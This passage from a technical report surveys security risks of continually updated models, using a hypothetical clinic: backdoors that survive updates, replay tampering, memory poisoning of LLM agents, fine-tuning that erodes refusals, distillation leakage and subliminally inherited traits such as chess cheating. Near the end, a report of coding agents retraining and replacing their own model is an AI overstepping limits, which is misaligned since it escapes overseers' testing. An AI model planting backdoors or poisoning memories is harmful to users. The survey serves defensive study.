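| Patch with varying position and colour | Two algorithms | 2 to 5 points lower than with a fixed patch |
| Orange ball in a photograph | Two algorithms | 82% and 86% |
| Baseball player's name in a post about hockey | One algorithm, ten tasks | 93% on average, 85% at its lowest |

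With the fixed patch, the attack's average success rate was about 90%, both for algorithms that limit changes to the network and for those that replay old data. Accuracy on clean data fell by about four or five points on average in most groups of tests, a drop that a developer could mistake for ordinary forgetting.

The backdoor lasted because it relied on parts of the network that mattered to the first task, and these changed little during later training. When the researchers planted it in randomly chosen parts instead, it stopped working from the second task onward.

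Guo and colleagues also tested two existing defences. SentiNet looks for a small region of an image that determines the model's answer, and I-BAU searches for changes that could act as triggers and retrains the model to ignore them. The attack's success rate fell from 90% to 89.5% with SentiNet and to 88% with I-BAU. But they had modified the attack to evade each defence, and they tested only one network, dataset and algorithm. The result shows that an attacker who knows the defence can get around it, but not how well either defence would stop an attacker who doesn't.

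A patient who can only send messages has neither kind of access these attacks need. The clinic is more exposed if it downloads its training code or hires a contractor to run an update.

Cui and colleagues studied an attacker who plants a backdoor in a language model before publishing it. They trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on clean examples of the original task, then on mathematics and programming. The first round of training cut a simple backdoor's success rate from 100% to 70% in the smallest model, and from 46% to 0% and 87% to 4% in the other two. A backdoor designed to persist still worked at least 99% of the time after both rounds.

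They then varied the second round for one of the models to see how methods that prevent forgetting affect the persistent backdoor:

| Second round of training | Attack success rate | Accuracy on the original task | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update all weights, no replay | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| Update all weights, replay clean old examples | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
| Freeze some weights | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

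The replayed examples did not contain the trigger, but they preserved the backdoor because the attacker had designed it so that training on the clean task would also reinforce it. Replay did not preserve simple backdoors, whose success rates in the two larger models were 0% and 2% after the same training. The clinic therefore can't rely on a clean replay buffer to remove a backdoor that came with a downloaded model. Training a new model to imitate the downloaded one may not remove it either, since *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes a type that can carry over even when the training data are clean.

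### Tampering with the choice of replayed examples

An insider may be able to damage a model without changing any data. In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) studied an attacker who controls only which saved examples the model replays, and can't alter the examples, their labels or the weights. They tested four replay methods on four image datasets, with a buffer of 500 images. The harder-to-detect version of the attack reduced the model's final accuracy by between a third and just over half. With plain replay on CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy fell from 50.4% to 29.3%.

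The study also simulated an auditor who checked how many examples the system replayed, in total and from each class. These checks often missed the attack. Sharshar and colleagues suggest making the selection of examples verifiable, with secure logs and a source of randomness that the insider does not control.

The clinic replays all 500 saved messages in every update, so to manipulate the replay, an insider would have to change which messages enter or leave the buffer. The clinic can choose the messages to save at random, using a seed it commits to in advance. A second staff member can then repeat the selection and check that it gives the same 500 messages. If the clinic chose messages by how useful they were for training, the auditor would also need the scores behind each choice and would have to trust the system that produced them.

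### False entries in written memory

The receptionists' assistant saves past requests and looks up similar ones later. An attacker who gets a false entry into this memory could influence answers to other people without changing the model's weights. Training the model further would not remove the entry, which stays until somebody deletes it or the system replaces it.

An attack that plants a false entry in an assistant's memory works only if the assistant saves the entry, retrieves it for a later request and acts on it. If the assistant saves 95% of false entries, retrieves a saved entry for 30% of relevant requests and follows it in 80% of those cases, the attack succeeds about 23% of the time. Testers should report each of these rates, because a high storage rate alone is weak evidence of harm.

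*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses a 2025 attack that used only ordinary requests to an assistant. Its developers reported that more than 95% of their false entries got into memory and that the attack achieved its aim more than 70% of the time on most datasets. The later paper objects that those tests largely used idealised conditions. The number of legitimate entries is particularly important because they compete with false ones for retrieval. Even so, false entries can have a disproportionate effect. *SMSR* (2026) cites a test in which ten poisoned entries in a memory of 110 (9%) made up 48% of what the assistant retrieved. It also gives a formal bound on how much legitimate entries dilute an attack. The clinic would have to recalculate such a bound as the memory grew, because an attacker can add entries too.

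*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten assistants. Their accuracy was 91% to 97% without poisoned memories, but poisoned memories moved 55% to 67% of answers toward the attacker's target. A defence that cleans memory entries reduced the overall rate to 27%, with a range of 8% to 37% across three levels of difficulty. Entries that arrived through tools or other assistants did more damage than those from users. The clinic should therefore test web pages, documents and booking systems as routes into memory, as well as what people type.

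A false memory can also have no effect until a relevant request triggers it, perhaps weeks later. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studied this in current assistants, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Warnings in the assistant's instructions helped, but not with every model, and attackers who knew the instructions could adapt to them. Detectors that read a model's internal activations worked better, reaching an AUC above 0.95 after training on only 125 documents. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against malicious instructions only partly cover memory poisoning.

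According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), one earlier attack through web pages worked only if the assistant stored the same text hundreds of times, so deleting duplicates would stop it.

### Screening, tracing and rolling back

Screening is meant to catch poisoned data or triggered inputs before they do harm. In Cui and colleagues' study, one detector caught 99% of inputs containing the trigger but also flagged 10% of clean ones. If five of the clinic's 2,000 monthly messages contained a trigger, a detector with those error rates would probably catch all five, along with about 200 clean messages. Staff could review 205 messages a month, but rejecting them automatically would remove a tenth of the clinic's legitimate data. If the wrongly flagged messages were mostly about rare conditions, rejecting them would make the model worse for patients with those conditions.

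The clinic could also wait a month or two before training on new messages. The delay would give it time to notice, for instance, that 30 new accounts have sent nearly identical text, but the model would also be slower to learn about a new vaccine or an outbreak.

Tracing depends on records that the clinic makes before anything goes wrong. For every message, including those in the replay buffer, it should log the account, the time its own server received the message, who assigned the label, and which updates used the message. It should also record the source of its training code and starting model.

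Suppose the clinic discovers the attack from March, April and June after its September update. An earliness of seven months means that February's version is the last unpoisoned one and that seven updates need rerunning. The clinic could go back to the February version immediately, although this would undo any security improvements made since then. As with an exact deletion, it could then rerun the updates without the attacker's messages and ask its partners to stop using the seven affected versions.

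The rerun needs the other patients' messages, which the clinic may have promised to delete. A shorter retention period protects patients but limits how far back the clinic can repair its model. The clinic can at least keep a secure copy of each earlier version, so it can return to one even if it can't rerun the updates that followed.

### Certificates against poisoning

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a model's output, or that no such attack can cause more than a stated amount of damage.

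**Voting by date.** Wang and Feizi train a separate model on each period's data and let the most recent ones vote. Suppose the clinic has 12 monthly models, and all but the oldest mark a message as urgent. An attack that began within the last four months can have changed only the four newest votes. The eight older models vote 7 to 1 for "urgent", so it would win 7 to 5 even if the attacker controlled the other four. With a fifth month, the attacker could force a 6–6 tie.

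The same vote withstands a four-month attack at any time in the year, because such an attack affects at most four models. If each model trained on the latest three months of data instead, the attack could affect six models and "urgent" could lose. In general, an attack lasting $\tau$ months can affect $\tau+n-1$ models when each trains on $n$ months of data.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on sorting news headlines into 41 categories, averaging about 2,700 headlines a month. With 24 monthly models, it lost little accuracy. For a sizeable share of headlines, it guaranteed the correct answer against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. However, the baseline accuracy was only 54%, and the method can guarantee a correct answer only when its prediction is already correct.

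The proof assumes that attackers cannot falsify dates and that each model depends only on data from its own period. It still holds after repeated updates, because each month a new model replaces the oldest one in the vote. But it does not cover the clinic's present system, in which each version starts from the previous one, so a poisoned message from March can affect every later version. Replay also violates the second assumption, because it reuses old messages in new periods. To use this certificate, the clinic would have to train its monthly models separately, without a shared buffer, from a starting model it trusted. Separate models would also make exact deletion easier.

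**Attackers who adapt.** Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider an attacker who watches the model and chooses each poisoned record in response. They assume that every arriving record has the same fixed chance of being poisoned and that poisoned values must lie within a known range. Their theorem limits the attacker's average long-run damage to at most

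$$\sup_{\theta,\,z}\;\Bigl[\ell(\theta)+\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')]-\lambda(\theta)\Bigr]$$

where $\theta$ is the current model, $z$ is the poisoned record, $\theta'$ is the model after the next update and $\ell$ measures the damage. The analyst can choose any function $\lambda$ and looks for one that makes the limit small. The $\lambda$ terms largely cancel over a long series of updates, because each update's $\theta'$ is the next one's $\theta$, which leaves the average damage.

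Suppose a system keeps a running estimate of an average whose true value is 50. If 1% of records are poisoned and none can exceed 100, the attacker can raise the long-run expected estimate to at most $0.99\times 50+0.01\times 100=50.5$, regardless of when the poisoned records arrive.

This certificate is designed for endless updates, but it limits only the long-run average, so one very bad month could still occur. It also assumes a fixed rate of poisoning, which a burst would violate. Bose and colleagues worked out usable limits only for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers. Their setup also assumes that each new model depends only on the previous model and the latest record, which is not true of a system that replays old messages.

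**Differential privacy.** Bose and colleagues note that differential privacy can provide guarantees against some limited kinds of poisoning. A guarantee that limits how much one message can change the model also limits how much harm one poisoned message can do. Ignoring δ, $j$ poisoned messages can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{j\varepsilon}$. Suppose training on clean data would produce a model that misjudges a certain chest pain message 1% of the time. At an ε of 0.5 for one update, five poisoned messages could raise this to at most about 12%. With ten, the limit is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

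If the five messages stayed in the replay buffer for 12 updates, adding up the privacy losses would make the guarantee useless. The guarantee remains useful over repeated updates only if the privacy limit covers the whole sequence. The clinic could cap each patient's total ε at 2, as described earlier, with a proof that covers attackers who respond to earlier versions of the model. A single patient could then raise the 1% risk to at most about 7%, however many messages they sent. But an attacker with five accounts would count as five patients, and the upper limit on the risk would again exceed 100%, so the clinic also has to check that each account belongs to a real person.

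## Checking whether an update has weakened existing defences

An update can make a model easier to attack even when the new data contains nothing malicious. If earlier training taught the model to resist attacks, that resistance is stored in the weights. New training changes those weights, so the model can lose its resistance in the same way that it forgets a skill.

Testers can check for this with adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. Someone who wants a faster appointment might reword a routine message until the clinic's model marks it as urgent. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the training data. An employee of a partner clinic could try thousands of wordings on the partner's copy and send the one that works.

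### The matrix of accuracy under attack

The clinic can add a second matrix to its ordinary accuracy matrix $R$. In the new matrix, $A(k,i)$ is the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $k$ when an attacker may alter the test messages. The clinic has to fix the attacker's limits in advance, for example by allowing changes to at most five words that leave the meaning intact. A message counts as correct only if the model gets it right in its original form and in every altered form that the attack tries. The results might look like this:

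| | General sorting | Vaccination | Patient app |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| After task 2 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| After task 3 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Ordinary accuracy on general sorting fell from 0.92 to 0.80 over the same updates, while accuracy under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.41. Backward transfer is −0.22 under attack and −0.075 without an attack.

Part of this loss is ordinary forgetting, because a message that the model gets wrong without an attack also counts as wrong under attack. To separate the two, the clinic can calculate the attack success rate on messages that the model would otherwise get right:

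$$\text{Attack success rate}=1-\frac{A(k,i)}{R(k,i)}$$

This rate rises from 20% to 49% for general sorting and from 21% to 31% for vaccination messages, although ordinary accuracy on the vaccination messages falls by only three percentage points.

Ordinary accuracy can stay the same when an update weakens a model's defences, because it doesn't measure the model's confidence. If the model's probability that a message about chest pain is urgent falls from 0.95 to 0.55, its answer is still right, but changing a single word might be enough to make it wrong.

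### Tests on image classifiers

*Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Khan, Shah and colleagues, 2022) tests attacks on handwritten-digit classifiers trained with eight continual learning methods. One of the attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel by a small amount in the direction that most increases the model's loss. Another, projected gradient descent (PGD), does the same in several smaller steps. The table shows results for attacks that count any wrong answer as a success.

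| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 78.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 66.3% | 0.1% | 16.4% |
| Distillation (Learning without Forgetting) | 73.6% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Replay of generated images | 96.3% | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| Replay of saved images (iCaRL) | 90.4% | 0.5% | 3.7% |

The first four models learned the digits in two groups of five, and the last learned them almost one at a time. The paper's captions describe the results measured under attack as reductions in accuracy, but those results fit the paper's conclusions only if they are the accuracy that remained. A third set of results, for models that were told which task each image came from, is too ambiguous to use.

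Khan and colleagues also found that older tasks were easier to attack than recent ones. However, classifiers without defences are generally easy to fool, and the paper's tables include no model trained on all the digits at once, so they don't show how much of the weakness comes from continual learning. PGD is usually the stronger of the two attacks but did less damage here, so its settings may have been too weak.

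Later work added defences, most commonly adversarial training, which includes attacked examples with their correct labels in the training data. *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combined it with a method that focuses on examples near the boundary between classes, but this requires keeping some old data.

Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, tested whether defences last when a developer can't revisit old data. They trained image classifiers on sequences of ten tasks and measured average accuracy and backward transfer on both ordinary and attacked images. Later tasks easily erased the defences. Adding an existing continual learning method often didn't help, and combining it with a defence could stop the method from working. When they combined elastic weight consolidation with a defence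 that makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the input, the model forgot almost as much as one with no protection against forgetting. The method and the defence each add a penalty to the loss, and the two penalties can push the weights in different directions.

Their own method restricts how each layer's weights may change. If $X$ contains the layer's inputs for old examples $x$, and $\Delta W$ is the change in its weights, the method aims for

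$$X\,\Delta W\approx 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial X}{\partial x}\,\Delta W\approx 0$$

The first condition keeps the model's answers on old examples the same. The second preserves how sensitive those answers are to small changes in the examples, which protects the defence. Imposing both conditions kept models more robust than combining existing methods, but left fewer ways for the weights to change when learning new tasks. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on unaltered images was slightly lower than with a method that imposes only the first condition. Imposing both also worked only against somewhat smaller changes to images than researchers usually test.

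The choice of attack also affected the results. Gradient Episodic Memory combined with the same defence did well on digits against FGSM and PGD, but much worse against AutoAttack, a suite of four stronger attacks. A developer who tested only with FGSM and PGD would have thought that the defence still worked.

### Robustness regressions

A robustness regression is a case that the previous version handled safely under attack but the new version does not. Regressions can occur even when the new version is more robust overall.

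In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) simulated updates by replacing one image classifier with another, drawing on seven designed to resist attacks. Even when the new model was more robust on average than the old one, about 2% to 6% of the test images became vulnerable.

In one of these updates, the share of images on which the attack succeeded fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. But 6.3% of the 2,000 test images (126) became vulnerable, so 7.2% (144) must have become safe. The change in the overall rate reflects only the net improvement of 18 images.

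The same arithmetic applies to ordinary mistakes. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) show that, when the previous version was the best so far, forgetting on a task equals the share of newly wrong cases minus the share of newly right ones. They updated malware detectors with three months of new apps at a time. On a dataset of 75,000 apps, a detector trained with synaptic intelligence newly missed 3.4% of malware after an average update, even though nobody had altered this malware to evade the new version.

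**Reducing regressions.** One remedy is positive-congruent training, which penalises the new version for departing from the old version's outputs, especially on examples that the old version got right. In the malware study, it cut the share of newly missed malware from 3.4% to 1.2%, while the share of malware caught fell only from 83.9% to 83.1%. On a larger dataset, newly missed malware fell from 2.9% to 1.8%, but the share caught fell from 85.0% to 81.2%. A developer should report both figures, because a detector that catches less malware has fewer correct detections that the next update could undo.

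Applied only to ordinary inputs, this remedy can destroy a defence. In the update with 126 regressions, Angioni and colleagues found that it roughly halved ordinary errors but raised the share of newly vulnerable images from 6.3% to 26.1%. They therefore designed robustness-congruent adversarial training, which searches for the attacked input $x'$ that gives the highest value of

$$\gamma L(y,f(x'))+\alpha D(f(x'),f_{\text{src}}(x'))+\beta\,\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{old}}\text{ is right on }x']\;D(f(x'),f_{\text{old}}(x'))$$

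and then trains the new model $f$ to make that value small. $L$ is the ordinary loss for the correct label $y$, and $D$ measures the difference between two models' outputs. The second term keeps $f$ close to $f_{\text{src}}$, a more robust model that the developer already has. The third keeps it close to the old model where the old model resisted the attack. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1.

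The table shows average changes over ten updates, compared with simply switching to the more robust model. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Ordinary errors | Errors under attack | Robustness regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-congruent training | −4.62 points | +15.14 points | +11.05 points |
| The same, with adversarial training | −2.59 points | +4.38 points | +2.16 points |
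| Robustness-congruent adversarial training | −1.62 points | +0.29 points | −0.18 points |

The new method hardly reduced regressions. Its main advantage was lowering ordinary errors without losing much robustness. These updates replaced one network with another trained for the same task, whereas the clinic keeps the same network and adds data, so the clinic's regression rate could be quite different.

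### A paired test between versions

The clinic needs to know whether a change in robustness is larger than chance would explain. Suppose it tests the old and new versions on the same 1,000 attack inputs, each based on a different message:

| | New version safe | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 775 | 25 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 190 |

The old version handled 800 inputs safely and the new one handled 785. McNemar's test uses only the 35 inputs on which the versions differ. If the update had made no overall difference, each of those 35 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. With $b$ newly failing inputs and $c$ newly passing ones, the test statistic is

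$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(25-10)^2}{35}\approx 6.4$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.01, so a neutral update would produce a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time. An exact coin-toss calculation gives 1.7%. The clinic therefore has fairly strong evidence that the update weakened the model. The estimated loss is 1.5 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 0.3 to 2.7.

The clinic has to test both versions on the same inputs because some are much harder than others. If it had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 inputs and found the same rates of 80.0% and 78.5%, the p-value would be about 0.41, so differences between the two sets could easily explain the gap.

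McNemar's test detects only an overall shift. The update by Angioni and colleagues made 126 images vulnerable, but because it also brought 144 improvements, the statistic is 1.2, which is not significant. The clinic should also read its 25 newly failing messages. If most of them are about chest pain, the average understates the danger of the update.

The p-value can also be misleading if the clinic creates ten wordings of each message and counts them as separate cases. A single weak spot could then produce ten failures, so the clinic should count one result per original message. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. With a cut-off of 0.05, 12 harmless monthly updates would have up to about a 46% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

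### Why attacks have to be rebuilt for each version

An attacker can adapt to each new version of a model, so 1,000 attack inputs built once and reused every month may miss new weaknesses. They include only attacks that worked, or nearly worked, on an old version.

Kim and Lee (2025) measured the difference in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100 in ten stages, used AutoAttack to build attacks against the version from each stage, and tested all the attacks on the final version. All four methods in the table use saved examples.

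| Training method | Attack built for version 1 | Attack built for version 9 | Attack built for version 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 64.8% | 66.3% | 92.8% |
| GDumb | 11.0% | 72.7% | 96.8% |
| ER-ACE | 44.3% | 48.7% | 86.2% |
| ER-AML | 27.3% | 37.5% | 83.5% |

The figures are attack success rates against version 10. Attacks only one version out of date missed much of the model's weakness. With ER-AML, a tester who reused them would have reported a success rate of 37.5% when an up-to-date attack succeeded 83.5% of the time. (Each attack used only the classes its version had learned, so the columns don't cover exactly the same images.)

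Many attacks built for earlier versions of a model still worked on later ones, especially simple attacks. With ER-ACE, FGSM attacks built for version 9 succeeded 79.3% of the time on version 10, almost as often as those built for version 10. Three defences based on adversarial training made old attacks less successful, but an FGSM attack built for version 9 still succeeded nearly half the time. An attacker without access to the clinic's latest version could therefore develop attacks on an older one.

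A fixed set can also favour the new version. If the clinic saved only the 300 rewordings that fooled the old version, the new version couldn't do worse on them, and any random change in its answers would look like an improvement, so the clinic should also keep attacks that the old version resisted. Once developers use the fixed set to choose training settings, or train on it directly, a good score may mean only that the model has learned those examples.

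The clinic can run two paired tests. In the first, it runs both versions on the same saved attack texts to see whether known attacks have started working again. In the second, it starts from the same 1,000 ordinary messages and builds new attacks against each version, with the same limits on changed words and attempts. Angioni and colleagues define robustness regressions in this second way, counting an image as a regression if they found no successful attack on the old model but found one on the new model. McNemar's test works for both, but in the second test the paired cases are the original messages, since the attack texts may differ.

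### When a language model stops refusing

Refusing harmful requests is an important defence for a language model. The receptionists' assistant, for example, should refuse to give a caller a neighbour's test results. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could weaken its refusals.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same problem in the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, film-review classification or programming, the models complied with harmful requests more often. The increase was larger when the training data included harmful examples. The paper treats the loss of refusals as a form of catastrophic forgetting and adapts several continual learning methods to reduce it.

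Harmless data can have this effect when it teaches a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) rewrote 100 ordinary requests in four ways, each more likely than the last to make the model refuse, and kept the original harmless answers. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 6% of the mildest rewrites and 88% of the most provocative ones. Fine-tuning on the rewrites it tended to refuse made it more willing to answer harmful requests outside the training data. Fine-tuning on the original requests barely changed how harmful its answers were.

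A parent might ask the clinic how many tablets would be dangerous for a child. The assistant should answer promptly and helpfully, but training it on many such answers might also make it more willing to help someone who wants to cause harm. Before fine-tuning, the clinic can run the current assistant on the requests in the training data and count how many it refuses. A high count is a warning, but the clinic still needs to test the new version even if the count is low.

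Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models more stable across a sequence of updates. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, they trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on six tasks in turn, including news classification and summarisation. Their method makes small changes to the numbers that represent each word, choosing the changes that most increase the loss, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. It also steers new training toward the average internal representation of the previous task. Average performance rose from 55.2 to 56.6, and forgetting fell from 3.4 to 1.5 points. The paper reports better robustness to adversarial changes as well.

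The method therefore improved robustness without an obvious loss of ordinary performance, but finding the worst changes takes extra computation. It also saves an average representation for each task, which the clinic's retention rules would also have to cover. With only 200 test examples per task, the small gain in performance could be due to chance. The clinic would have to test refusals separately, because resisting small changes in the input is different from refusing harmful requests.

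The clinic could prepare 500 requests that the assistant should refuse and 500 similar ones that it should answer, such as a patient asking for their own results after an identity check. Without the second group, an update that made the assistant refuse everything would look like a success. The clinic can use McNemar's test to compare the old and new versions on each group. Language models often give different answers to the same request, so the clinic should first run the old version twice and count how many results change without an update. It should also give both versions the same number of attempts at each request.

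These tests protect the clinic only if every change to the model goes through them. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report by the AI security company Irregular, describes coding agents that retrained and replaced the model they ran on during routine maintenance. Tests run only before planned releases can miss such changes. The clinic can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights it tested and configure its servers to load only weights that match.

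## Testing knowledge that passes from one model to another

A fingerprint proves only that a file has not changed. A partner clinic that receives the file still has to test how the model behaves and what it reveals. Partners may also use the clinic's model to train their own models. Those models can carry traces of patients' messages, or unwanted behaviour, to organisations the clinic has never dealt with.

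### Four routes

*A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) describes networks of continually learning systems that exchange what they have learned. The systems could do this in several ways, which differ in how much they reveal and how hard they are to reverse.

| Route | What the receiver gets | What the sender reveals | Can the sender recall it? |
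|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights or add-on modules | Everything stored in the file | Whatever an attacker with full access can extract | Only if every holder deletes its copies |
| Gradients in federated learning | The direction in which the sender's data would push a shared model | Possibly whole records, if the batch is small | Not after the shared model has used them, except by retraining |
| Shared examples | Records, or synthetic imitations of them | Everything in the records | The files, perhaps, but not their effect on models already trained |
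| Distillation | Labels, text or probabilities from the sender's model | Any influence that records have on those outputs | No, except by retraining the student |

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, note that privacy is often the main reason for choosing it, but that attackers still try to get around its protections. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) describes keeping raw data local as a way to reduce privacy risks. It does reduce them, but a gradient can still contain a record. Suppose the first layer of a model computes $Wx+b$, where $x$ lists how often each word occurs in a message. For a single message, the gradients are

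$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\delta x^{\top}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=\delta$$

Dividing any row of the weight gradient by the matching entry of the bias gradient gives the input $x$, provided that entry isn't zero. If the row is (0.3, 0, 0.6) and the entry is 0.3, the message contained the first word once, the second not at all and the third twice. With 50 messages in the batch, the same division gives only a weighted mixture of the messages. A partner that sends gradients should therefore use large batches, clip the gradients and add noise, as in private training.

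### What a student reveals about the teacher's records

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs, usually by training on a fixed set of texts. In on-policy distillation, the student instead generates its own answer. The teacher computes next-token probabilities at each point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The developer may also give the teacher a reference answer that the student never receives. For example, the clinic could give the teacher a patient's message and the doctor's confidential note, but give the student only the message.

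A note shown only to the teacher can still leak private information to the student, because the note changes the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the note mentions lupus, and this raises the teacher's probability for the word "autoimmune" from 0.05 to 0.40. Training then pushes the student's probability toward 0.40, so the note affects the student's weights.

Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, tested whether an attacker could detect such records. They cite earlier work, including *Students Parrot Their Teachers* by Matthew Jagielski and colleagues (2023), which showed that distillation can leak membership information about the training data of both teacher and student. Their own attack starts with a question and its reference answer, and works as follows:

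1. Train eight reference models in the same way as the student, on similar data that excludes the record.
2. Give the student the question and the reference answer, and sample eight new answers.
3. For every token in those answers, take the logarithm of the student's probability and subtract the highest value from any reference model.
4. Keep positive gaps as they are, multiply negative ones by 0.04, and average them all.

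If the student gives a token a probability of 0.60 and the best reference model gives it 0.30, the gap is ln 2, or 0.69, and counts in full. If the figures are reversed, the token contributes only −0.03. Shrinking negative gaps matters because, in one mathematics experiment, only about 7% of tokens had a positive gap. In the same experiment, an ordinary loss attack on the reference answers had an AUC of just 0.516, because training had never directly made those answers more likely.

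Lu and colleagues attacked 15 students, made by training each of five small language models separately on mathematics, medical exam questions and programming. Their attack had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing attack on each student. The existing attacks improved a lot when they also used answers newly sampled from the students, and the strongest reached 0.826, so using these answers accounts for most of the gain. With only the students' text and no access to their probabilities, Lu and colleagues' attack still found 19% to 39% of the medical training records at a 1% false positive rate, though it needed thousands of queries for each record.

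The researchers also tried two defences. The table shows the results for one student on medical questions.

| Training method | Gain in exam accuracy | AUC | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update all weights | 4.0 points | 0.97 | 74.0% |
| LoRA | 2.5 points | 0.79 | 26.8% |
| LoRA with differential privacy, ε ≈ 8 | 0.04 points | 0.50 | 2.3% |

This attack had little success against the private student, but that student had learned almost nothing. An ε of 8 is also too large to guarantee any protection at this false positive rate.

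These conditions are hard for an attacker to meet, because the attacker needs the question, the reference answer, the teacher, the training settings and similar data. The students also made about four to eight passes through their data. However, the clinic's partners might know a patient's message and diagnosis from a referral, and the clinic itself makes three passes.

If the clinic trains the teacher with differential privacy, the guarantee for the teacher's training data also holds for a student that learns from the teacher's answers to public questions. The guarantee doesn't cover confidential notes that the clinic shows the teacher during distillation. To protect those notes, the clinic has to train the student with differential privacy.

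To measure leakage by this route, the clinic can distil a student from a teacher, the test copy it trained on canaries, and use the student to rank the canaries. If the clinic shows the teacher confidential notes, it should mix in invented notes and run Lu and colleagues' attack on the invented ones.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A different risk for the receiving model is that it may pick up behaviour that nobody can see in the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers give a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls" and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune a student model on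 the remaining replies, without the instruction, and the student often starts to name owls as its favourite animal.

The filter rules out an open mention of owls, but a tester also needs to know that the trait came from the teacher and not from the extra training. To check this, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, fine-tuned a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its replies to unrelated requests. They trained a control student on the original model's replies to the same requests. The first student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while the control student scored 26.6%. In another experiment, students trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students.

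The effect fails under some conditions, and later work has narrowed several of them:

- **A different base model.** Dubiński and colleagues report that, in the 2025 study, the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.
- **The wrong model or trait.** *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models, and none for a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans.
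- **A different system prompt.** Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a student to prefer wolves. At one setting, it named them 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% with none. The original model's rate was 8.9%.
- **Too little data for the training method.** Nief and colleagues found no effect when they updated all the weights. Feng and colleagues found the same with 25,800 number sequences, but a strong effect with 500,000.

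Feng and colleagues found that limiting how much a model changes made the hidden transfer stronger. They trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that loved cats. One student, whose weights could all change, named cats 3% of the time. Another, trained with the smallest LoRA module, named them 87% of the time. Penalties on the size of weight changes also helped large LoRA modules pick up the trait. This is a concern for continual learning because elastic weight consolidation uses a related penalty. The researchers did not test that method, so the clinic can't assume that a method against forgetting also keeps out unwanted traits.

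A sender can also pass on a trait just by choosing which real examples to share. Logit-linear selection starts with pairs of replies to a prompt $p$, where people preferred $r^+$ to $r^-$. It scores each pair by how much an instruction $s$ strengthens a model's preference for $r^+$:

$$w=\ln\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p,s)}{\pi(r^-\mid p,s)}-\ln\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p)}{\pi(r^-\mid p)}$$

If the preferred reply is twice as likely as the other without the instruction and three times as likely with it, the score is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used this method to select 25,000 pairs from 740,000. Training on these pairs made models more sycophantic or more malicious, depending on the instruction, than training on random pairs did. The effect also appeared in four models unrelated to the one used to select the pairs,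 so using a different base model is not a complete defence.

### Inherited backdoors

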